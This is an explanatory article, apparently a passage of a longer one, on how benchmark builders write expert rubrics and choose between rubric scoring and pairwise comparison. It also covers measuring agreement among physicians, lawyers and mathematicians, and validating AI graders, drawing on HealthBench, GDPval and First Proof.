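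The scores on the changed questions therefore have two possible explanations, and both may be true. All seven models scored between 43% and 52% after the repairs, although their scores on the original exam had ranged from 20% to 40%. The questions may have been fairly easy and only looked hard because of their faults, as the model filter would lead one to expect. Or the repairs may have moved some answers towards what most models say, which would also help the weaker models most. Giving a sample of the repaired questions to specialists who had seen neither the old answer key nor the new one would help separate the two explanations.

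One of the repairs shows how hard it can be to judge whether an answer is wrong. The question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which one AI model drafts text quickly and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what share of the draft the second model can be expected to accept when the two models are identical. The chance of acceptance is the second model's probability for that piece divided by the first model's, up to a maximum of 1. For identical models the ratio is exactly 1, which is the new key. The original key was "less than 1", because drafting and checking use different routines on the graphics chip and round numbers slightly differently. The repair is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who has run the test on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer. Adding "in theory" to the question would have made 1 the clear answer.

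## How do experts define a good answer to an open-ended question?

Experts define a good answer to an open-ended question with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. Unlike an answer key, a rubric can be flawed even when every item on it is true, because it may leave out something vital or give a minor detail as many points as a life-saving one.

### Points for and against in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the usual point of comparison for later medical rubrics. It consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message that the tested model has to answer. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to a comparison by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the response should do, and negative points penalize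 something it shouldn't. An AI grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. An invented rubric gives 10 points for warning that the combination can cause serious bleeding, 7 for suggesting a safer painkiller and 5 for listing signs of bleeding that need urgent care. It deducts 8 points for telling the user to stop taking warfarin without asking a doctor. A response that gives the warning, lists the signs and tells the user to stop taking warfarin without asking a doctor earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of the 22 available points, or 32%. If the physician who wrote the rubric had left out the penalty, the same response would score 68%, even though stopping warfarin can lead to a stroke.

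When experts grade an answer with a rubric, one sentence can decide most of its score. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested their own company's medical assistant on a message about a patient with hemophilia who was bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure was falling despite treatment. The rubric they show gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 if the response never directs the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and no instruction to call for help, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 of 25 points, or −12%. Opening with an instruction to call the intensive care team would have raised the score to 68%. Putting the same instruction at the end would have avoided the penalty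 without earning the 10 points, for a score of 28%.

Published descriptions differ on what to do with a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues set it to zero, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps it negative for the individual conversation. If a model scores 60% on half the conversations and −40% on the other half, its average is 10% if the negative scores are kept and 30% if they are set to zero. Two HealthBench results are comparable only if the researchers treated negative scores the same way.

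Every conversation counts equally in the average, no matter how long its rubric is. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI search summaries, reports between 2 and 48 criteria per conversation, so a single criterion can account for half of a conversation's result or hardly affect it.

About 85% of the criteria in that study applied to one specific conversation. The rest came from a set of 34 criteria shared across conversations, such as those on referring a user to emergency care. Shared criteria let researchers compare the same behavior in many situations, but *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a response met one. Each criterion also has one of five labels (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following), so researchers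 can see whether a model loses points mainly for false statements or for omissions.

About 70% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe something to include, so a longer response has more chances to earn points. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 cases based on clinicians' queries and adjusts scores for response length.

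### Writing criteria that a grader can check

*ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that graders can't apply without making another judgment, in this case how much certainty is too much. A better criterion specifies which claim is uncertain and what the response should say about that uncertainty.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes instructions for an AI model that writes medical rubrics, which would also suit human authors. If a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 0.9 mg/dL, the criterion should require that value, because a response that reports 9.0 would still satisfy "mentions the creatinine value". When a conclusion is debatable, the instructions call for a criterion that tests the reasoning behind it, so that responses don't lose points for a conclusion many physicians share.

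*Xpertbench* requires each checkpoint to cover a single requirement that a grader can mark true or false. "Identifies the tax risk and proposes a remedy" breaks this rule, because a response may do only one of the two. Splitting it into two checkpoints lets the grader mark each part separately and lets the expert give the remedy more points than the diagnosis.

Criteria should also be independent. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of AI research reports, has its annotators avoid overlapping criteria because they count the same mistake twice. The hemophilia rubric counts the call for help twice, which can make a difference of 20 points when only 25 are available. The physician may have intended this, but a reader who sees a list of separate weights could easily miss it.

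Rubric criteria often can't be completely independent. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate the experiments in 20 AI research papers. An agent can't reproduce a result without first writing working code, so one that fails an early criterion will usually fail later ones. The rubrics list criteria in order of dependence but don't record exactly which ones depend on which.

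Short examples can make a criterion clearer. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), another test of research reports, found that AI graders agreed more closely with humans when expert-written criteria included concrete examples. Agreement fell by 15–20% when an AI model rewrote the criteria at greater length and added its own qualifiers and examples, probably because the longer versions slightly changed the meaning or emphasis.

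### How many criteria, and how to add them up

There is no standard length for a rubric, and builders combine the criteria in quite different ways.

| Evaluation | Criteria per item | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Median of 11 | −10 to +10 | Points earned as a share of the positive points |
| *Xpertbench* | Mostly 15–40, with an average of 17 | 1 to 10, plus a label of essential, important or optional | Weighted checkpoints |
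| ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues | Exactly 30 | All equal | No credit below 10 criteria |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | 69 to 1,963 | Relative to neighboring criteria | Weighted average, calculated up a tree |

Experts usually set weights by judging how much each criterion matters to the whole answer. *ResearcherBench* uses a scale of 1 to 3, with 3 for points central to the question, 2 for supporting points and 1 for extras. The *Xpertbench* experts could give each criterion any weight from 1 to 10. When a score is a share of the available points, only the ratios between weights matter, so weighting every criterion 10 produces the same scores as weighting every criterion 5.

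Moderate changes in weight often matter less than the choice of criteria. In the warfarin example, raising the value of the safer painkiller from 7 to 10 points would lower the score from 32% to 28%, and raising the penalty from 8 to 10 would lower it to 23%. Leaving out the penalty more than doubled the original score.

Zheng and colleagues don't use weights at all. Their benchmark, ClinConsensus, has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each. In a pilot, rubrics with too few criteria missed core content and rubrics with too many spread the evaluation over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32. Zheng and colleagues were concerned that a response could collect scattered points while missing the substance of the case, so they give no credit for meeting fewer than 10 criteria. If a response meets *s* of the 30, then

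credit = max(0, *s* − 9) / 21

A response that meets nine of the 30 criteria scores 0%, one that meets 10 scores 5%, one that meets 20 scores 52%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 32.9% under this rule. Across 11 models, responses met 60% of the general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of the criteria about the medical content of the case.

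The threshold is based on answers that physicians at major Chinese hospitals wrote for 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded those answers with the same rubrics. The answers met 10.2 criteria on average, so the threshold is 10, but the median was nine, which means at least half of them would earn no credit. The rubrics apparently call for a much more thorough answer than a doctor normally writes. All 11 AI models met a larger share of the criteria than the physicians did, but this doesn't show that the models' advice was better, since doctors may leave out what they consider obvious or unimportant. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that weighting all criteria equally doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is.

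Starace and colleagues had much larger tasks and organized their criteria as a tree. At the top is the replication of the whole paper, and below it are the paper's main contributions. They divided these into smaller requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The grader marks only the requirements at the ends of the branches. The score for each higher item is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

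Suppose a paper has a main experiment with a weight of 3 and a minor one with a weight of 1. The main experiment is graded on working code, with a weight of 1, and on a result that matches the paper's, with a weight of 2. An agent that writes the code but gets the wrong result earns 1/3 for the main experiment. If it also completes the minor experiment, its total is (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 50%.

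This tree structure prevents a long list of small requirements from dominating the score. In the largest PaperBench rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 final criteria concern whether the agent ran particular code. In a flat list with equal weights, they would make up 92% of the score. In a tree, their share depends on the weights of their branches, which the rubric writers set by importance.

### Finding the criteria that are missing

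A reviewer can check every criterion in a rubric without noticing that others are missing. Having several experts write lists independently helps, and the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many criteria are still missing. Suppose one expert lists 12 criteria and another lists 10, with six on both lists, for a total of 16 different criteria. The second expert found half of the first expert's criteria, so the second expert's 10 may be about half of all the criteria that matter. That would make about 20 in total, including four that neither expert listed. The real number is probably higher, because experts tend to think of the same obvious points.

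Some benchmark builders also give rubric writers a list of general criteria to consult. Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians 73, covering topics such as warning signs, missing patient information and follow-up. The physicians adapted the rubrics to each case, and about 42% of the criteria in the benchmark appear in only one case.

The person who did the original work may know requirements that outsiders would miss. For each PaperBench rubric, two research engineers wrote a draft, colleagues reviewed it, and an author of the paper being replicated then corrected it, often over several rounds. Each rubric took many tens of hours. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Even so, they note that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid, because someone has to choose which parts are important to replicate.

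Criteria can also come from an existing body of knowledge. Huang and colleagues built theirs from Wikipedia, following links outward from 48 starting topics and turning each link into a fact that a report should cover. They score breadth across subtopics and depth within them separately, then combine the two scores. This produced 44,102 criteria for 144 research questions, or about 306 each, which is more than any expert would write by hand. The best agent's combined score was 57%. But a good report doesn't necessarily need every connection found on Wikipedia, and the agents were given only a general question, so some of the missing 43% may be material that a sensible author would leave out.

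Even a careful rubric can fail to credit a good response that its author didn't expect. For a patient with high blood pressure, a criterion might require the response to recommend the DASH diet. A response that recommends a Mediterranean diet would get no credit, even though that diet can also lower blood pressure. After seeing this response, the physician who wrote the criterion could change it to "recommends an eating pattern shown to lower blood pressure, such as the DASH diet". The builder then has to regrade earlier models with the new criterion.

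In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read three to five AI-written notes about the same medical visit, choose the best and the worst, and only then write a rubric. An AI grader used it to score each of those two notes three times. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest.

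The test catches rubrics that contradict their author's judgment. Of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created, 3,060 passed, although some of the others may have been early drafts. Passing is fairly weak evidence of quality, because a rubric only has to put two notes in the right order, and an irrelevant rubric could do that up to half the time. Comparing notes also won't remind the clinician of an important fact that all the notes leave out.

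### Should the points come from guidelines or clinicians?

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun et al., 2025) objects that the people who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria gave no clear reason for ranking one above another. Different items may therefore apply different standards, and readers can't tell whether a high-scoring response follows the medical evidence.

Their alternative begins with a clinical guideline for non-small cell lung cancer and the studies behind it, which they collect by following citations up to three steps back. For each question, an AI agent specifies the type of patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomized trials and weaker kinds of evidence. It uses what it finds to write an answer and extract criteria, with a source for each. The published set has 1,691 criteria for 92 questions.

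The agent sorts the positive criteria into three tiers. The correct treatment is a "must-have", an important condition on its use is a "should-have", and optional monitoring advice may be a "nice-to-have". Negative criteria have separate tiers based on how much harm an error could cause. One critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, reduces the score to zero. In the warfarin example, a response with dangerous advice scores 32% under HealthBench's formula, but it would score zero under GAPS if the rubric classed that advice as a critical error.

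Chen and colleagues are right that a criterion should have a source where one exists, because other physicians can then check it. But the source doesn't determine how many points the criterion should be worth. A guideline may strongly recommend a drug without implying that naming it deserves twice as many points as mentioning a side effect. In GAPS, someone still has to choose the points for each tier, and an AI agent assigns criteria to the tiers. The strength of the evidence can also be a poor guide to importance, since a patient with collapsing blood pressure needs emergency help whether or not a randomized trial has shown it.

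The main argument for clinical judgment is that a good answer depends on the patient. Shah and colleagues point out that the right content of a medical note varies with the patient's history, the type of visit and the customs of the practice. They cite a study in an emergency department where raters using a fixed, general-purpose form hardly agreed. Guidelines also don't cover every case. One GAPS question is about managing a small lung nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy, for which guidelines give no direct recommendation. Whoever writes that rubric has to reason from similar cases, as a clinician would. Chen and colleagues themselves call human validation essential.

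A physician can combine the two approaches by taking the facts from a guideline, setting the weights for the particular case and writing down the reason for any weight that could determine the result. This would address much of the objection without treating a guideline as a scoring system.

### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Some expertise is hard to put into criteria. The clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study had particular trouble with patients' emotions, treatment plans and who had said what. Evaluators can instead show an expert two responses and ask which is better.

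Yang and colleagues tested rubric scoring and pairwise comparison with the same 51 lawyers, on 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, such as drafting a reply brief or analyzing a contract. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate), following instructions about six qualities, including precision, completeness and analytical depth. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a rubric or compared such documents in pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

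| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level document ranked first | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation for comparisons, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each level a strength *θ*, and the chance that level A beats level B is

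e^*θ*ₐ / (e^*θ*ₐ + e^*θ*ᵦ)

Pooling explains how the correlation can be so high when individual lawyers were right only two-thirds of the time. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 judgments. If each judgment has a 67% chance of being right and they are independent, the majority is right more than 90% of the time. More judgments don't help a rubric that lacks the relevant criteria, because the scores converge on the wrong order.

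The rubrics did badly mainly because their criteria rarely distinguished the documents. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria across quality levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Some rubrics were also very short, and one had only two criteria. The result may therefore reflect these particular rubrics more than rubrics in general. A rubric written to test the six qualities in the instructions would probably have done better.

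The documents' length is a bigger problem for the comparisons. The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's share of the choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

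If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, these figures imply that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time when the documents are the same length. That is close to the 54.2% for the rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too. The longer documents may also have contained more useful analysis. Still, about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent documents was associated with length, so the advantage of comparisons over rubrics could be much smaller than the main results suggest.

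The time saved also depends on the number of responses. Three responses require three rubric scores or three comparisons. Six require six scores, which take about 28 minutes at the median speeds, or 15 comparisons, which take about 29 minutes. Ten require 10 scores or 45 comparisons, and the comparisons take nearly twice as long. A builder can save time by skipping some pairs and estimating the ranking from the rest.

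Comparisons also don't show whether the better response is good enough to use. Two briefs may both miss a filing deadline, and the lawyer still has to choose one. A rubric can record the missed deadline, so the developer knows what to fix. Comparisons are probably better for ranking a few models on persuasive writing, while rubrics are more useful for setting a pass mark or finding out why a model failed. The best-and-worst test in Shah and colleagues' study combines the two, using a comparison to check whether the rubric reflects what its author values.

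### Rubrics that AI drafts and experts edit

An AI model can write a rubric much more cheaply than an expert can. In Shah and colleagues' study, clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which costs $29.50 at $100 an hour, while OpenAI's o3 wrote one for about two cents. Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing software in the study, funded the clinicians' work.

Shah and colleagues then used both kinds of rubric to rank 10 notes per case from each of seven versions of the software. For the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics put roughly 74–79% of pairs of notes in the same order, while a clinician's rubric and the AI's did so for only 67–72%. For the last three versions, the figures were 69–72% for two clinicians and 71–73% for a clinician and the AI.

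Agreement between clinicians fell partly because the later notes were better and so harder to tell apart. Shah and colleagues attribute the AI's gain to better rubrics, but the AI wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics can't have improved between software versions. A more likely explanation is that the early notes had faults that the clinicians' criteria caught and the AI's missed, and that the later notes had fewer of them. If so, an AI-written rubric works best when the responses are already good and may miss the failures that matter most. As Shah and colleagues point out, two rubrics can also produce the same ranking while rewarding different things.

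*RubricRAG* (2026) compares AI-written rubrics with human ones from HealthBench and *ResearchRubrics*. Without examples, the models captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Their rubrics were closer to the human ones when they were given rubrics for similar questions. Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that models such as o1 couldn't write a reliable PaperBench rubric from start to finish, but today's models are much stronger and might do better.

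*ClinAlign* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on expert editing. It compares a model trained with AI-drafted rubrics to one trained with the same kind of rubrics after physicians had revised them. The model trained with the revised rubrics did better on six of seven scores across three benchmarks, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and worse on the seventh, by 3.6 points. Editing therefore seems to help, at least for training. The experiment doesn't test whether an edited draft is as good as a rubric that an expert writes from scratch.

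*Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that automatically drafts criteria, adds missing ones and removes misleading ones. The paper still recommends that experts review every rubric, and predicts that this will take far less time than writing one by hand. The *Xpertbench* experts also started from AI drafts.

A plausible AI-written draft can narrow the expert's attention. A physician who reads 20 reasonable criteria will probably correct a wrong dose, but may not notice that the draft never mentions pregnancy. Experts can reduce this risk by writing down the most important criteria before they open the draft. They can then add anything the AI missed to the rubric and check the draft for points they forgot.

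## How reliable are expert graders and the AI graders that replace them?

Developers test an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with those of experts, but experts often disagree with each other. If an AI grader matches a physician's verdict 80% of the time, the other 20% may be the AI grader's mistakes, the physician's mistakes, or cases where either verdict is reasonable. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two physicians agree on the same cases.

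### How often physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the HealthBench physicians. Each verdict is a yes or no on whether a response meets a criterion, and each pairing of a response with a criterion is a case. Of the 29,511 cases, 94% have verdicts from exactly two physicians, so most disagreements have no majority.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate was lowest (19%) in conversations that test how a response deals with uncertainty, and highest (30%) in those that test whether a response asks the user for missing information. It was 26% for emergency referrals, where a wrong verdict could matter most.

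Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds fairly good. But the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two physicians who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would both say "met" in 59.3% of cases (0.77 × 0.77) and both say "not met" in 5.3% (0.23 × 0.23). Chance agreement is therefore 64.6%, and kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. The physicians' agreement was thus a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. The insurance experts in *InsClaimBench*, who applied written rules, reached a kappa just above 0.8.

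Kappa depends on the share of criteria marked as met as well as on how often the graders agree. If the physicians had marked only half of the criteria as met, the same 77.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.55. A low kappa can therefore mean that most responses were good and the few failures were hard to agree on. Comparing kappas from two evaluations is risky unless their pass rates are similar.

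### Why physicians disagree

Most of the obvious explanations for disagreement between physicians account for very little of it. Some physicians are stricter than others, but the physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Leaving out the seven physicians whose grading stood out most lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points. Physicians didn't agree noticeably more when they graded within their own specialty, but that test was weak because each physician's specialty had to be guessed from the cases they graded.

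The choice of criterion explains 15.8% of the variation in whether a response passes, but at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. So criteria differ more in how hard they are to meet than in how much disagreement they cause. Criteria that ask for a value judgment led to slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A statistical model that used the full text of the conversation, response and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

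About 82% of the variation in verdicts remains unexplained. Two physicians may read a sentence differently, or one physician may give different verdicts on different days. The data can't separate these possibilities, because no physician graded the same case twice. Day-to-day variation is certainly plausible. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

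The most useful clue comes from a separate set of labels, in which physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty each conversation contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information roughly doubled the rate of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty, surprisingly, made almost no difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit the evidence is unclear, even if they would choose different treatments.

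*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* treats this result cautiously because the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variance, and it concludes that the limits on agreement are largely structural. That may be too pessimistic, because explained variance tends to be small for yes-or-no outcomes even when a factor has a large effect on the rate. Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases across the three groups in the table. If missing information causes the higher rate in the last group, and a builder could remove its effect, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, a drop of nearly a third.

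Filling in the missing details would change what the test measures, since real users leave things out and a good model should notice. It is probably better for the criterion to specify what the response should do about the gap. Two physicians are more likely to agree on whether a response "asks how long the fever has lasted before recommending treatment" than on whether it "seeks appropriate context".

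### Comparing professional work in GDPval

The experts in GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation, had a more open-ended job. Its 1,320 tasks take a professional seven hours each on average. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing.

To grade the 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues gave experts from the relevant occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables to rank. The main result is how often the experts preferred a model's work to a human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade every result, so each model required 1,980 comparisons and at least as many hours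 of expert time.

The comparisons were blind, but an expert familiar with the models could have guessed which was which, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same work,

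agreement = 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an AI grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time. In these figures, choosing opposite sides counts as no agreement, and a tie paired with a choice of one side counts as half agreement.

The five-point gap is more significant when agreement is measured against chance. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The experts exceeded that rate by about 21 points and the AI grader by about 16, or three-quarters as much. This comparison is rough, because chance agreement rises when one side usually wins. If two graders each picked the human's work at random 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of comparisons. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which may be partly because everyone expected the human to win, though bad work is also easier to recognize.

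Agreement of 71% is too low to rely on one expert's verdict about one document. It matters much less for a model's overall score, because random differences between experts mostly cancel out over nearly 2,000 comparisons. But if experts share a preference, such as most experts in an occupation liking polished formatting more than their clients do, adding comparisons won't remove its effect on the score.

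Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard their AI grader as a full substitute for experts. It had no internet access and could run only Python, so they excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading. It also agreed less with experts when it graded the work of capable OpenAI models, which is worrying because the grader is itself built on one.

### How mathematicians refereed AI proofs

Mathematicians might agree with each other more than physicians or managers do, since a proof is either valid or it isn't. The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round, in which 30 mathematicians refereed 39 proofs by four AI systems. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names and assigned two or three specialists to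 each proof. The referees met at Harvard for two days. Peer review of a proof typically takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Each referee recommended one of four verdicts, and an editorial board turned the recommendations into a single decision. The first two verdicts count as a pass.

| Verdict | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
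| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that can't clearly be saved | 19 |

The line between minor and major revisions is difficult to draw, and some referees asked where it lay. The organizers told them to imagine that a mathematician from the field had corrected the error. The revision was minor if the referee would be confident enough not to check the correction. This is a good rule because referees already know how to decide whether a correction needs checking, so they don't have to interpret the word "minor".

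The published summaries describe two clear disagreements between referees. One referee called a proof in computability theory essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to follow. The second disagreement was over a proof about matroids, which are structures that generalize independence in algebra. The proof relied on a "fact" that the literature doesn't contain. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a way to prove it. They debated whether the proof needed major revisions or should be rejected, and the board rejected it.

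Neither disagreement affected whether the proof passed, but the scores still aren't exact. The board judged that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved six problems. Scientific American reported its score as six or seven because some answers were borderline. Server errors also kept ProofCouncil from answering another problem, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought it might well have solved.

The referees may have agreed so often partly because they weren't fully independent. They were told to reach their own verdicts, but they worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions. Being able to ask probably made the verdicts more accurate, since one specialist could clear up another's misunderstanding. It also means that their agreement isn't directly comparable with that of physicians who graded alone.

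Reaching these verdicts took a lot of work. The AI systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and hurried through the hardest ones. In one proof of a geometry problem, the system quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. Another proof used a result that holds "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows negligible exceptions, as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, quotes Abouzaid as saying one of the round's main findings was how hard the solutions were to check.

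The four verdicts also combined correctness and citation in a single grade. A correct proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly it cited earlier work. Two proofs of a problem about Möbius bands passed, though a journal would probably have rejected them for closely following a published paper, and even reusing its labels, without citing it.

In the next round, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations, according to First Proof's announcement (2026). ProofCouncil solved nine. Referees could also give negative scores, so a system was better off submitting nothing than submitting a wrong proof that someone had to read.

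In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a proof passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Under this rule, the result can depend on the number of referees. A proof that gets a 1 from one referee and a 0 from another passes, but a 0 from a third referee would make it fail. The paper also warns against combining its two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

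### How to validate an AI grader

To validate an AI grader, a builder starts with a sample of responses from the kinds of models it will grade. At least two experts and the AI grader each grade every response, using the same instructions and without seeing each other's verdicts. The builder then compares how often the AI grader agrees with an expert to how often the experts agree with each other. Without the experts' agreement rate, the builder can't tell whether 75% agreement between the AI grader and an expert is poor or about as good as anyone could expect.

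Raw agreement can be misleading. A program that marked every HealthBench criterion as met would be useless as a grader, but it would agree with a physician 77% of the time, almost exactly as often as another physician does.

HealthBench therefore uses *macro-F1*, which gives both verdicts equal weight. For each verdict, the F1 score is

F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *d*)

where *b* is the number of cases in which both graders gave that verdict and *d* is the number on which they disagreed. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". In 100 cases, the program that always says "met" would agree with a physician on 77 and disagree on 23. Its F1 is 154/177, or 0.87, for "met" and zero for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

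HealthBench's AI grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' grades. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison in 2026 on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. A score of 0.681 is what one would expect from graders who agree on 77.5% of cases and mark 77% of criteria as met. If GPT-4.1 marks criteria as met at the same rate, its 0.707 corresponds to agreement on about 79% of cases, about two percentage points more than the physicians.

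This is a decent result, but it covers only a small share of HealthBench's criteria. The physicians gave verdicts only on the 34 criteria that many conversations share, most of which call for judgment. The great majority of criteria apply to a single conversation and are often more concrete, such as whether the response says that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. GPT-4.1 may well be more accurate on those, but the comparison with physicians didn't include them.

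Validation can also go out of date. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI search summaries, but checked the model's accuracy on HealthBench's existing physician-graded examples. This was a reasonable choice because the researchers had no clinical expertise. However, it assumes that GPT-4.1 grades a 2026 search summary as well as it graded a 2025 chatbot answer.

Good validation sets are often small because detailed expert grades are scarce. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the First Proof referee reports to test AI graders of mathematical proofs. The reports are unusually useful because they describe each error and where it occurs, so a grader can't get full credit for rejecting a flawed proof without finding the actual mistake. After exclusions, however, the set contains only 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct. A grader that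 rejected every proof would be right about 81% of them. A grader that accepted all three correct proofs could still wrongly reject a large share of correct proofs in general, since three successes are compatible with a true rate of wrongful rejection of up to about 63%.

A large number of labels can also come from a small sample. The annotators for DRBench Pro judged 3,695 pairs of reports and criteria, but those pairs covered only 12 reports. If an AI grader has trouble with one report's unusual structure, it may get dozens of related criteria wrong at once. The results may therefore be much stronger evidence of the AI grader's accuracy on those 12 reports than on the other 2,292 it marked.

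The human labels also limit what a validation can show. Even the carefully selected annotators in Peng and colleagues' study of rubric checking in agent tasks agreed with an independent group on only 90.4% of criteria. When an AI grader differs from such labels on 10% of criteria, someone has to check the individual cases to find out whether the grader or the label is wrong.

When graders give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, builders can measure the average distance between the AI grader's score and the expert's. They can also compare that distance with the 18.7% gap between research assistants and biologists in the pilot by Dev and colleagues. An AI grader that did no better than the assistants would be a poor substitute for an expert, even if its scores correlated well with the expert's.

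### Is matching the experts good enough?

Researchers often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling for AI graders, and conclude that an AI grader is good enough once it gets there. The first part of this argument is mistaken. Suppose each physician gives the right verdict 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77

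In HealthBench, physicians agree with each other 77% of the time, but a perfect grader would agree with each physician 87% of the time. An AI grader that agrees with physicians only 77% of the time is wrong about as often as a single physician, in 13% of cases.

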